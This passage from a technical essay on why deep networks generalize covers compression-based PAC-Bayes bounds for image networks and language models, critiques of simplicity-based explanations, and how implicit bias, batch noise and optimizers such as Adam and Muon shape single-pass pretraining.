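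A compression program offers another way to choose $P$. Zhou, Veitch and colleagues (2018), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale*, pointed out that every compression scheme amounts to a judgement about which models are plausible, because it works well only if the probable models get the short codes. They took a small convolutional network with 431,000 weights, removed all but 1.5% of them and rounded the rest to 16 values. The compressed file was 8.1 kilobytes, and allowing for the network's tolerance of noise in its weights saved another 1.9 kilobytes. This gave a bound of 46% on the error rate for MNIST with all ten digits. They also proved, as a partial converse, that a learner that overfits badly must on average produce classifiers with long descriptions, because its classifiers carry information about their training examples.

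Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*, compressed much further by restricting training to a random subspace,

$$\theta = \theta_0 + A w,$$

where $w$ has far fewer entries than $\theta$. The starting point $\theta_0$ and the matrix $A$ are random and don't depend on the data, so the description only has to include $w$. They rounded its entries to a few values, which training also adjusted, and gave the commonest values the shortest codes. Their MNIST network took 0.38 kilobytes.

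| Data | Guessing | Bound by the method of Zhou and colleagues | Bound by Lotfi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 90% | 46% | 11.6% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 90% | 91.6% | 32.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 90% | 100% | 58.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 99% | 100% | 94.6% |
| ImageNet | 99.9% | 96.5% | 93.5% |

The same paper reports a bound of 16.6% for CIFAR-10, which Wilson cites to show how tight these bounds can be. This bound explains much less about generalization than the 58.2% bound. Lotfi and colleagues obtained it by training a network on part of the data, centring $P$ on the result, and computing the bound from the remaining examples. Nearly all the learning happened in the first stage, which the bound doesn't cover. They showed that the second stage adds almost nothing to an ordinary test on held-out data, and they argued that only bounds with a $P$ chosen independently of the data help to explain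 generalization.

### What the bounds track

Loose bounds can still be informative if they change when generalization changes. On CIFAR-10, Lotfi and colleagues found that a convolutional network compressed better than a fully connected one with the same number of weights, which gave it a better bound. When they shuffled the pixels, the convolutional network lost this advantage. When they shuffled the labels, the bound was 100% for both networks, whatever the dimension of the subspace. Training with full batches instead of SGD hardly changed the bound (75.3% against 74.7% on CIFAR-10 with a residual network), which agrees with other evidence that gradient noise isn't essential for generalization.

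Larger networks tend to generalize better, but Lotfi and colleagues acknowledged that their compression bounds favoured smaller ones. Wilson nevertheless lists their paper among those whose bounds can tighten as networks grow.

Their guarantee also covers the compressed network, which makes more training errors than the original. Zhang and Louis found that as the number of examples grew, the compressed network's training error rose towards its test error, while the description length hardly changed. They concluded that the bound is tight mainly because of this large training error, and may measure the quality of the compression scheme more than the reason the original network generalizes. The constant description length seems a weaker objection, because fixing the dimension of the subspace largely fixes the file size, and the bound is supposed to shrink as that size is spread over more examples.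 The objection about training error is serious, because the networks that started the debate fit their training data perfectly. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (2025) is an attempt to bound the error of the trained network itself.

### Language models

Lotfi and her colleagues then extended the method to text in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023), which gave the first informative bounds for such models. The usual loss is the number of bits needed to encode each token (a word or part of a word) using the model's predictions. This loss has no upper limit, but the Occam bound requires one, so they smoothed the predictions by spreading some of the probability evenly over all possible tokens. Spreading a tenth of it over 50,000 tokens, for example, caps the loss at 18.9 bits. They counted each document as a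 single example because the tokens within a document depend on one another.

To shorten the description, they combined a random subspace with the low-rank weight changes of LoRA. The combination gave an informative bound on how often the model's first guess is wrong, which LoRA alone did not.

*Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (2024) counts each token, rather than each document, as an example. If documents average 1,000 tokens, this multiplies $n$ by 1,000 and shrinks the gap term by a factor of about 32 for a given description. Wilson reports that the newer bounds cover models with billions of weights.

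Marc Finzi and colleagues studied how such a bound changes with scale in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (2025). When engineers split a computing budget most efficiently between model size and data, the number of weights per training token stays roughly constant. The variance of the loss across tokens and the performance lost by rounding the weights, which are also in the bound, both fall as models grow, so the bound improves. This is encouraging for compression as an explanation, but it has little bearing on networks with far more weights than examples, because the data here grow along with the model.

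### The case that compression is enough

The bounds take the code as given and don't explain why training on real data should produce a compressible network. In a 2023 paper on the no-free-lunch theorems, Micah Goldblum, Finzi, Wilson and a colleague argued that this happens because real data tend to have low Kolmogorov complexity and neural networks are biased toward it.

Nearly all the labellings that the no-free-lunch theorems average over are incompressible. In any one code of the kind used above, at most one binary labelling in 1,024 has a description that saves ten bits or more. If real problems come mostly from this tiny compressible part, a learner that favours short descriptions can do well on many of them despite the theorems. Wilson recounts evidence that larger language models generate sequences of lower complexity than smaller ones. Networks designed for images also have provable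 guarantees on quite different data, such as tables.

Wilson went further in 2025, writing that "understanding deep learning does not require rethinking generalization, and it never did." He argued that a model needs only the flexibility to fit anything and a soft preference for simple fits. His penalized polynomial, now of order 150, can fit pure noise but follows a simple curve when the data do. A Gaussian process fits CIFAR-10 perfectly even with some labels altered, and its test accuracy declines gradually as more labels are altered, much as Zhang and colleagues had found for networks. Wilson considers neural networks distinctive mainly because they learn their own features, work on many kinds of data, and have paths of low loss connecting separately trained solutions.

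His examples show that neural networks aren't the only models that can fit noise and still generalize. The compression bounds explain less of this than he suggests. If 10% of the labels of 50,000 images are changed to random wrong classes, recording those changes takes at least 39,000 bits on average, so the Occam bound for a network that fits them all cannot fall below 52%, or 42% in the sharper form. Yet the network's true error on equally noisy data could be close to 10%. The bound is still below the error rate of random guessing, but it greatly overstates the harm done by the memorized noise.

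### Simple classes and simple models

In August 2026, Sterkenburg and colleagues objected that accounts like Wilson's use the word "simplicity" for something the classical theory never covered. That theory requires the class of models to be simple, and its guarantee holds for every source of data, so nobody has to assume that simple models are more likely to be true. In the newer accounts, training selects a simple individual model, such as one with a small norm or a short program. Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no comparable theorem for individual models. They argue that calling this preference Occam's razor hides a substantial assumption about which models are good.

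They add that the simplicity of an individual model depends on the language used to describe it. Changing the language can turn a short description into a long one, or the reverse. The capacity of a class of models doesn't depend on this choice, and a class of low capacity may consist entirely of complicated models.

The Occam bound illustrates their point. Before seeing any data, a theorist could assign the one-bit codeword "0" to a function that would take a million bits to write in an ordinary programming language. If that function fit 50,000 examples, its error rate on new data would be at most 0.6 percentage points higher than on those examples, with 95% confidence. The guarantee holds because the theorist chose the codeword in advance, however complex the function is in any other language.

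Wilson had already answered the objection that the bounds depend on the choice of programming language. Changing the language adds at most the length of a translator, which he puts at kilobytes, compared with terabytes of data. This is a good reply for a large language model but not for the image networks, because even a one-kilobyte translator is 8,000 bits long. Adding that to the 8,000-bit network in the first example raises the limit on its gap from 24 to 33 points, and the MNIST network of Lotfi and colleagues is smaller than such a translator.

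Their own results include a clear case of language-dependence. When they described CIFAR-10 networks relative to weights trained on ImageNet instead of random weights, the bound fell from 58.2% to 35.1%. Both bounds are valid, but the second code is better because it gives short descriptions to networks suited to photographs. The choice of code is therefore part of the inductive bias.

The same question arises for a newer use of compression in *Why don't machine learning research agents overfit?* (Roth, 2026), which argues that AI agents doing machine-learning research avoid memorizing their benchmarks because the strategies they learn fit into a few tokens. Such a short strategy presumably makes sense only to a reader who already knows a good deal about machine learning.

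### Whether the bounds close the gap

Sterkenburg and colleagues reply in a footnote that compression bounds are tight only if the models that fit the data are compressible under the chosen prior, so the link to generalization depends on an assumption about the problem.

That criticism is too strong when applied to the bounds themselves. One can compress a network and measure the file, so there is no need to assume that the network is compressible. If the file is short and the compressed network's training error is low, the guarantee holds for any source of independent examples.

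But the theorem behind it is about classes of hypotheses. At most $2^{8000}$ hypotheses can have codewords of 8,000 bits or fewer, and the classical bound for a class of that size gives the same 24 points. A short description helps because few hypotheses can have one in any given language. Sterkenburg and colleagues therefore treat Wilson's theorem as a version of structural risk minimization, a classical method that trades fit against the complexity of nested classes.

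Their objection does hold against the larger explanation. The experiment with shuffled labels shows that whether training reaches a compressible network depends on the data, and no bound explains why training on photographs reaches one. They consider three ways to explain this.

The first is to assume that the world is simple. The philosopher Eddy Keming Chen, for example, has proposed as a basic principle of reasoning that simpler propositions are more likely to be laws of nature. Sterkenburg and colleagues think this assumption is too strong to make in general. The success of machine learning might be evidence that the world is simple, but using the world's simplicity to explain that success would then be circular.

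The second is that people make the data simple when they choose categories, collect examples and discard unsuitable ones. This is plausible for a curated collection like CIFAR-10, but much less so for text taken from the internet with little selection.

The third approach is to look for the relevant structure in one domain at a time. In 2025, Robert Batterman and James Woodward argued that deep networks are well suited to exploit particular features of photographs, namely correlations between pixels and statistics that follow power laws. Sterkenburg and colleagues call this approach a retreat because it gives up the generality of the classical theory. But researchers can measure such statistics without training a network, which avoids the circularity.

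It also allows for domains where a preference for simplicity does harm. Damien Teney and colleagues found in 2025 that the simplicity bias of ReLU networks is nearly optimal for classifying images but inadequate for tasks such as learning from tables. This finding and the guarantees that Goldblum and colleagues derived for image networks applied to tabular data can both be true, despite seeming to conflict. A bound is informative if it guarantees better performance than guessing, and a network can achieve that with a bias far from the best one for the task.

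## Implicit bias when training makes a single pass

In the random-label experiments, networks saw every image many times and eventually fit all the labels. In pretraining, a language model usually learns to predict the next token of an enormous collection of text, most of which it sees only once. The loss on each new batch, measured before the weights change, therefore estimates the loss on unseen text, which leaves hardly any generalization gap to explain.

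The gradients have the same property. If $z$ is a fresh example and $R(\theta)$ is the expected loss on new data, then

$$\mathbb E_z\big[\nabla\ell(\theta;z)\big] = \nabla R(\theta),$$

so each step of SGD is a noisy step down the true loss. On a second pass this no longer holds, because the weights already depend on the examples. Nor can the model interpolate, since text is partly unpredictable. If the next word is equally likely to be "tea" or "coffee", even a perfect model has a loss of one bit there.

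Inductive bias still affects what a model learns first, which matters when training ends long before the loss reaches its minimum. It also affects which model results from training when many have the same loss, and these models may behave differently on other tasks or after further training.

### Gradient noise without repetition

If the noise of small batches steers training towards better solutions, it might do so whether or not the examples repeat. In *Beyond Implicit Bias*, Vyas, Morwani and colleagues (2023) trained the same models with and without repeated examples. They trained a residual network either on five million synthetic images in the style of CIFAR-10 or repeatedly on 50,000 of them. They trained GPT-2-small, a language model with 124 million weights, either on fresh web text or on a repeated sample of about 100 million tokens. For ImageNet, they used ten passes with data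 augmentation to approximate a single pass. They compared models after the same number of steps, without accounting for the extra computation that large batches need.

With repeated data, large batches had lower loss at first but then plateaued at a higher loss than small ones. With fresh data, large batches had lower loss throughout, so the only advantage of small batches was that they used less compute.

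To check whether noise had sent the models down a different and worse path, Vyas and colleagues raised GPT-2's batch size from 64 to 512 about 60% of the way through training. The loss dropped quickly, then followed the curve of a model trained with large batches from the start, shifted in time. They also found that, soon after the switch, the image network's predictions differed from those of a large-batch model with the same loss about as much as two large-batch models' predictions differed from each other. They call the shared route the "golden path".

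A loss with one weight, $\tfrac12 w^2$, shows how this can happen. Its gradient is linear in $w$, so the noise averages out and the mean weight follows the noiseless path exactly. With a step size of 0.1 and gradient noise of variance 1, the weight's fluctuations around that path eventually add about 0.026 to the loss. Increasing the batch size eightfold reduces this to 0.003, and more than 98% of the drop happens within 20 steps.

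Networks don't have quadratic losses, so the evidence for a golden path comes from the experiments, which used fairly small models and varied only the batch size. Smith and colleagues had derived an implicit penalty on differences between batch gradients that also applies to a single pass, but it had no visible effect on the predictions in these experiments. Weight decay sometimes improved one-pass training, even though there was no overfitting to prevent.

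### Equal loss, different models

Two models can make the same predictions on pretraining text and still represent it differently. *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2022) studied such models using artificial text. The researchers generated the text from sources whose probabilities they knew, including a random grammar and an existing language model, so they could calculate the lowest loss that any model could reach. They trained models to fill in missing tokens until the loss was close to that minimum. They then froze the models and trained a linear classifier on the internal representations to recover, for example, the grammatical category at a given position in the sentence.

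The table shows results for the random grammar, where the minimum loss is 3.196. AdamW is a version of Adam that applies weight decay separately from the gradient.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Task A | Task B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer with 235 million weights, AdamW | 3.204 | 89.9% | 49.2% |
| Same transformer, trained to do badly on such tasks | 3.206 | 83.1% | 42.3% |
| Lookup table of the true probabilities | 3.196 | 71.2% | 39.7% |

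A large enough transformer could implement the lookup table, but ordinary training doesn't find that solution. The last two rows are artificial cases, so they show how much models with the same loss can differ, not how much ordinary models do. In two comparisons closer to practice, larger models were 2.0 to 6.9 percentage points more accurate than smaller ones at almost the same loss, depending on the source of the text, and accuracy kept rising after the loss had stopped falling.

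Liu and colleagues explain this by flatness. When a network fits every label, its gradient noise can vanish, but in language modelling it never does. Suppose a model gives a token probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, and $p$ is correct. The gradient with respect to $z$ is $p-1$ when the token appears and $p$ when it doesn't, so its variance is $p(1-p)$. That is also the curvature of the loss. The same equality holds for all the weights together, so the noise is strongest in the steepest directions, and as at the edge of stability, the resulting swings push the average position towards lower curvature. For SGD with small steps $\eta$ and batch size $B$, they proved that the weights drift along the set of minima according to

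$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} = -\frac{1}{4B}\,\nabla\,\mathrm{Tr}\,H(\theta),$$

where one unit of $t$ is $1/\eta^2$ steps, $\mathrm{Tr}\,H$ is the sum of the curvatures in all directions, and the gradient is taken along that set.

In the experiments, this sum was 8.0 for the normally trained transformer and 19.3 for the one trained to do badly, and their accuracies on a third task were 55.7% and 50.2%. This is again a correlation, and the usual objections to flatness apply. But the theorem does not contradict the golden path. All the models along the drift make identical predictions on pretraining text, so comparing those predictions could not reveal the drift. The drift also starts only near the minimum loss, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that reaching this point on real, large-scale text currently takes too much computation.

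### Optimizers and reachable functions

An architecture determines which functions a network can represent, but Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025) argue in *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This* that the optimizer limits which of those functions training can reach. For instance, recurrent networks can in principle carry out any computation, but vanishing gradients may prevent training from finding the weights to do so. The paper recommends choosing an optimizer for the kind of solution it produces as well as its speed.

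In one of their demonstrations, a small network learned MNIST three times in a row, with the pixels rearranged differently each time. They compared SGD and AdamW with Shampoo, an optimizer that also accounts for how a change in one weight affects the gradients of others. Starting from the same weights, the network trained with Shampoo forgot less of the earlier tasks, and its representations occupied fewer dimensions.

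Pascanu and colleagues also describe an optimizer that multiplies each weight's step by $|w|^\beta$. With $\beta = 1$, a weight of 1 moves 100 times as fast as a weight of 0.01 with the same gradient. Small weights therefore tend to stay small, much as they do in a diagonal network with squared weights. The researchers accept that redesigning the network would achieve the same thing, but point out that someone who fine-tunes an existing model can't change its architecture and can still choose the optimizer. They describe their examples as closer to thought experiments than to a new method.

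### Adam and Muon

Muon is a larger test of the argument because developers have used it to train models such as DeepSeek-V4. The margin theorems for Adam and Muon apply to linear classifiers trained for a very long time, which is very different from making a single pass through text. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) instead examined the order of learning.

In a two-layer linear network with small starting weights, gradient descent makes a component of strength $s$ grow exponentially at a rate proportional to $s$, so learning it takes time proportional to $1/s$. Idealized Muon moves every component of each layer at the same constant speed, so the product of the two layers grows like $t^2$ and reaches $s$ after a time proportional to $\sqrt s$. If two components have strengths 4 and 1, gradient descent takes four times as long to learn the weaker one. Idealized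 Muon learns both at once and finishes the weaker one in half the time it needs for the stronger one.

A network that learns everything at once can miss what the parts have in common. In one task, seven input channels each encode four symbols in their own way, and seven output channels must reproduce the same four answers. Training covers only 14 of the 49 pairings of input and output channels. SGD and idealized Muon both fitted these 14 perfectly, but only SGD gave the right answers for the other 35. The network's shared layer had a rank of about 4, the smallest possible, when trained with SGD, and a much higher rank when trained with idealized Muon.

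In a second test, images of digits had an added pixel that revealed the label. SGD relied on the digit's shape for longer than Muon did, but when the pixel was bright enough, Muon relied on the shape more. So which optimizer was better depended on the data. These experiments used small models and mostly compared Muon with SGD, so they provide little evidence about Muon's advantages over Adam.

Other work favours Muon over Adam. *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (2025) found that Muon learns rare classes better, which should help with text, where many facts appear only a few times. *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam* (2026) reports that Muon's features also work better on corrupted inputs and new tasks when both optimizers have equal training budgets and separately tuned step sizes.

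The largest comparison gave the opposite result for long pretraining. Li, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap*, pretrained language models with 30 to 600 million weights in nearly 600 runs, then fine-tuned them in 29,000 more. They measured how well each model learned the new task and how much its loss on the original text rose. Muon always gave the lower pretraining loss, but after fine-tuning on mathematical questions, AdamW gave the better combination of the two measures if pretraining had been long enough. The reversal came at 320 tokens per weight for the smallest models and at 10 for the largest. A common recipe uses about 20, so the reversal can occur in ordinary practice.

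Li and colleagues trace the reversal to the scores that models give to possible next tokens. They take the correct token's lead over the average wrong score and divide it by the spread of the wrong scores. A lead of 12 with a spread of 4 gives a ratio of 3, while a lead of 10 with a spread of 2 gives 5. A higher ratio makes the prediction less vulnerable to disturbances that scale with the spread. Muon had the higher ratio after short pretraining, and AdamW had it after long pretraining. The researchers also proved a similar trend for a single step in a simple model of memory, with plain gradient descent in place of AdamW.

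How much this matters in practice is unclear. *Optimizer-Model Consistency* (2026) found that models forget less when the same optimizer is used for both pretraining and fine-tuning. *The Ephemeral Cost of Switching Optimizers Across LLM Training Stages* (2026) also found that using the same optimizer reduced forgetting of pretraining text, but it did not improve final performance. At 1.2 billion weights, using more Muon in fine-tuning generally helped, regardless of which optimizer was used for pretraining.

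Flatness doesn't settle the comparison either. Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, steered pretraining towards flatter minima and reduced forgetting by up to 80% in small models. In a model with about a billion weights, a short phase of such training reduced it by 31%. This intervention is better evidence that flatness helps than a correlation would be. But *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that Muon ended fine-tuning in minima 1.2 to 2.8 times flatter than AdamW's, with nearly identical loss curves. The results are compatible, because flatness after fine-tuning need not match flatness after pretraining, but it would be premature to claim that one optimizer generally finds flatter and therefore better models.

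### When the data run out

Training can make a single pass only while there is enough fresh text. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) report in *Pre-training under infinite compute* that the computation spent on pretraining grows fourfold a year, while web text grows by about 3%. They simulated a shortage by limiting models to 200 million tokens and allowing as many passes over that text as improved the results.

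Overfitting returned. With too many passes, the loss on new text rose, and even with the number of passes tuned for each size, a model with 1.4 billion weights did worse than one with 600 million. Much stronger weight decay fixed this. Engineers commonly set it to 0.1, but the best values were 0.8 for 150 million weights, 1.6 for 300 million and 3.2 for the two larger sizes. The loss then fell steadily with the number of weights $N$, in billions:

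$$L(N) \approx 3.43 + \frac{0.05}{N^{1.02}}.$$

This gives 3.60 for 300 million weights and 3.47 for 1.4 billion. The largest model had seven weights per token, 140 times the usual ratio. Zhang and colleagues had found that image networks generalize without explicit regularization, though less well. Here, explicit regularization determined whether a larger model was better or worse.

Averaging the predictions of separately trained models helped more than making one model larger. As the number of models with 300 million weights grows, the fitted curve approaches a loss of 3.34, or 3.27 if each model makes more passes with less weight decay. A large group therefore works best when its members are more overfitted than the best single model. Kim and colleagues suggest that the members may pick up different features of the data. Using both larger models and more of them should match the loss of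 the standard recipe with 5.17 times less data. Kim and colleagues extrapolated all these limits from a few small models, but they measured the overfitting and its cure directly.

### Estimating a hidden penalty

Mathematicians can derive the implicit bias of only a few simple procedures. Rudoler and colleagues try to measure it instead. They assume that the trained weights $\hat\theta$ minimize the loss plus some unknown penalty $\mathcal R$, so that at those weights

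$$\nabla\mathcal R(\hat\theta) = -\nabla L(\hat\theta).$$

The right-hand side is easy to compute. One then chooses a family of penalties and finds the member whose gradient fits best. For the penalty $\lambda\lVert\theta\rVert^2$, the answer is

$$\hat\lambda = -\frac{\nabla L(\hat\theta)\cdot 2\hat\theta}{\lVert 2\hat\theta\rVert^2}.$$

If a model has a single weight of 2 and the loss still has a slope of −0.4 there, the estimated $\lambda$ is 0.1. A second version compares the actual training steps with those the loss alone would produce, so it can also detect a bias that acts during training.

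They first tested the method on cases with known answers. It recovered L1 and L2 penalties of moderate strength from ReLU networks, but did poorly when the penalties were very strong or very weak. It also recovered the penalty that Barrett and Dherin had derived for finite steps.

For early stopping in a linear regression with ten inputs, theory predicts a penalty described by 55 numbers, but one training run gives only ten equations for finding them. Ten runs on different data were enough to recover the penalty. Retraining with a simpler penalty of ten numbers, fitted to a single run, gave exactly the early-stopped weights, even though this penalty differed from the one theory predicts.

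Rudoler and colleagues trained 480 networks on MNIST with different dropout rates, a case without a known answer. In linear models, dropout acts like an L2 penalty adapted to the data, and the estimated $\lambda$ tended to rise with the dropout rate. But a plain L2 penalty accounted for little of the gradient. When they replaced dropout with the fitted penalty in ten networks, median test accuracy was 97.85%, compared with 98.345% with dropout and 97.86% with neither, so the penalty reproduced almost none of dropout's benefit.

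The estimate was also positive for networks trained without dropout. The margin theory suggests why. The usual classifier loss keeps falling as the weights grow, even after a network has fitted its data. The method attributes this remaining slope to a penalty on large weights, so unfinished training can look like regularization.

Nobody has yet applied the method to a large language model. The main difficulty is separating the effects of the optimizer, the explicit penalties and the several stages of training, which requires repeating the training with one component removed. Published weights often come without the training data or optimizer state needed to do this. Model size is less of an obstacle, because more weights also supply more equations.
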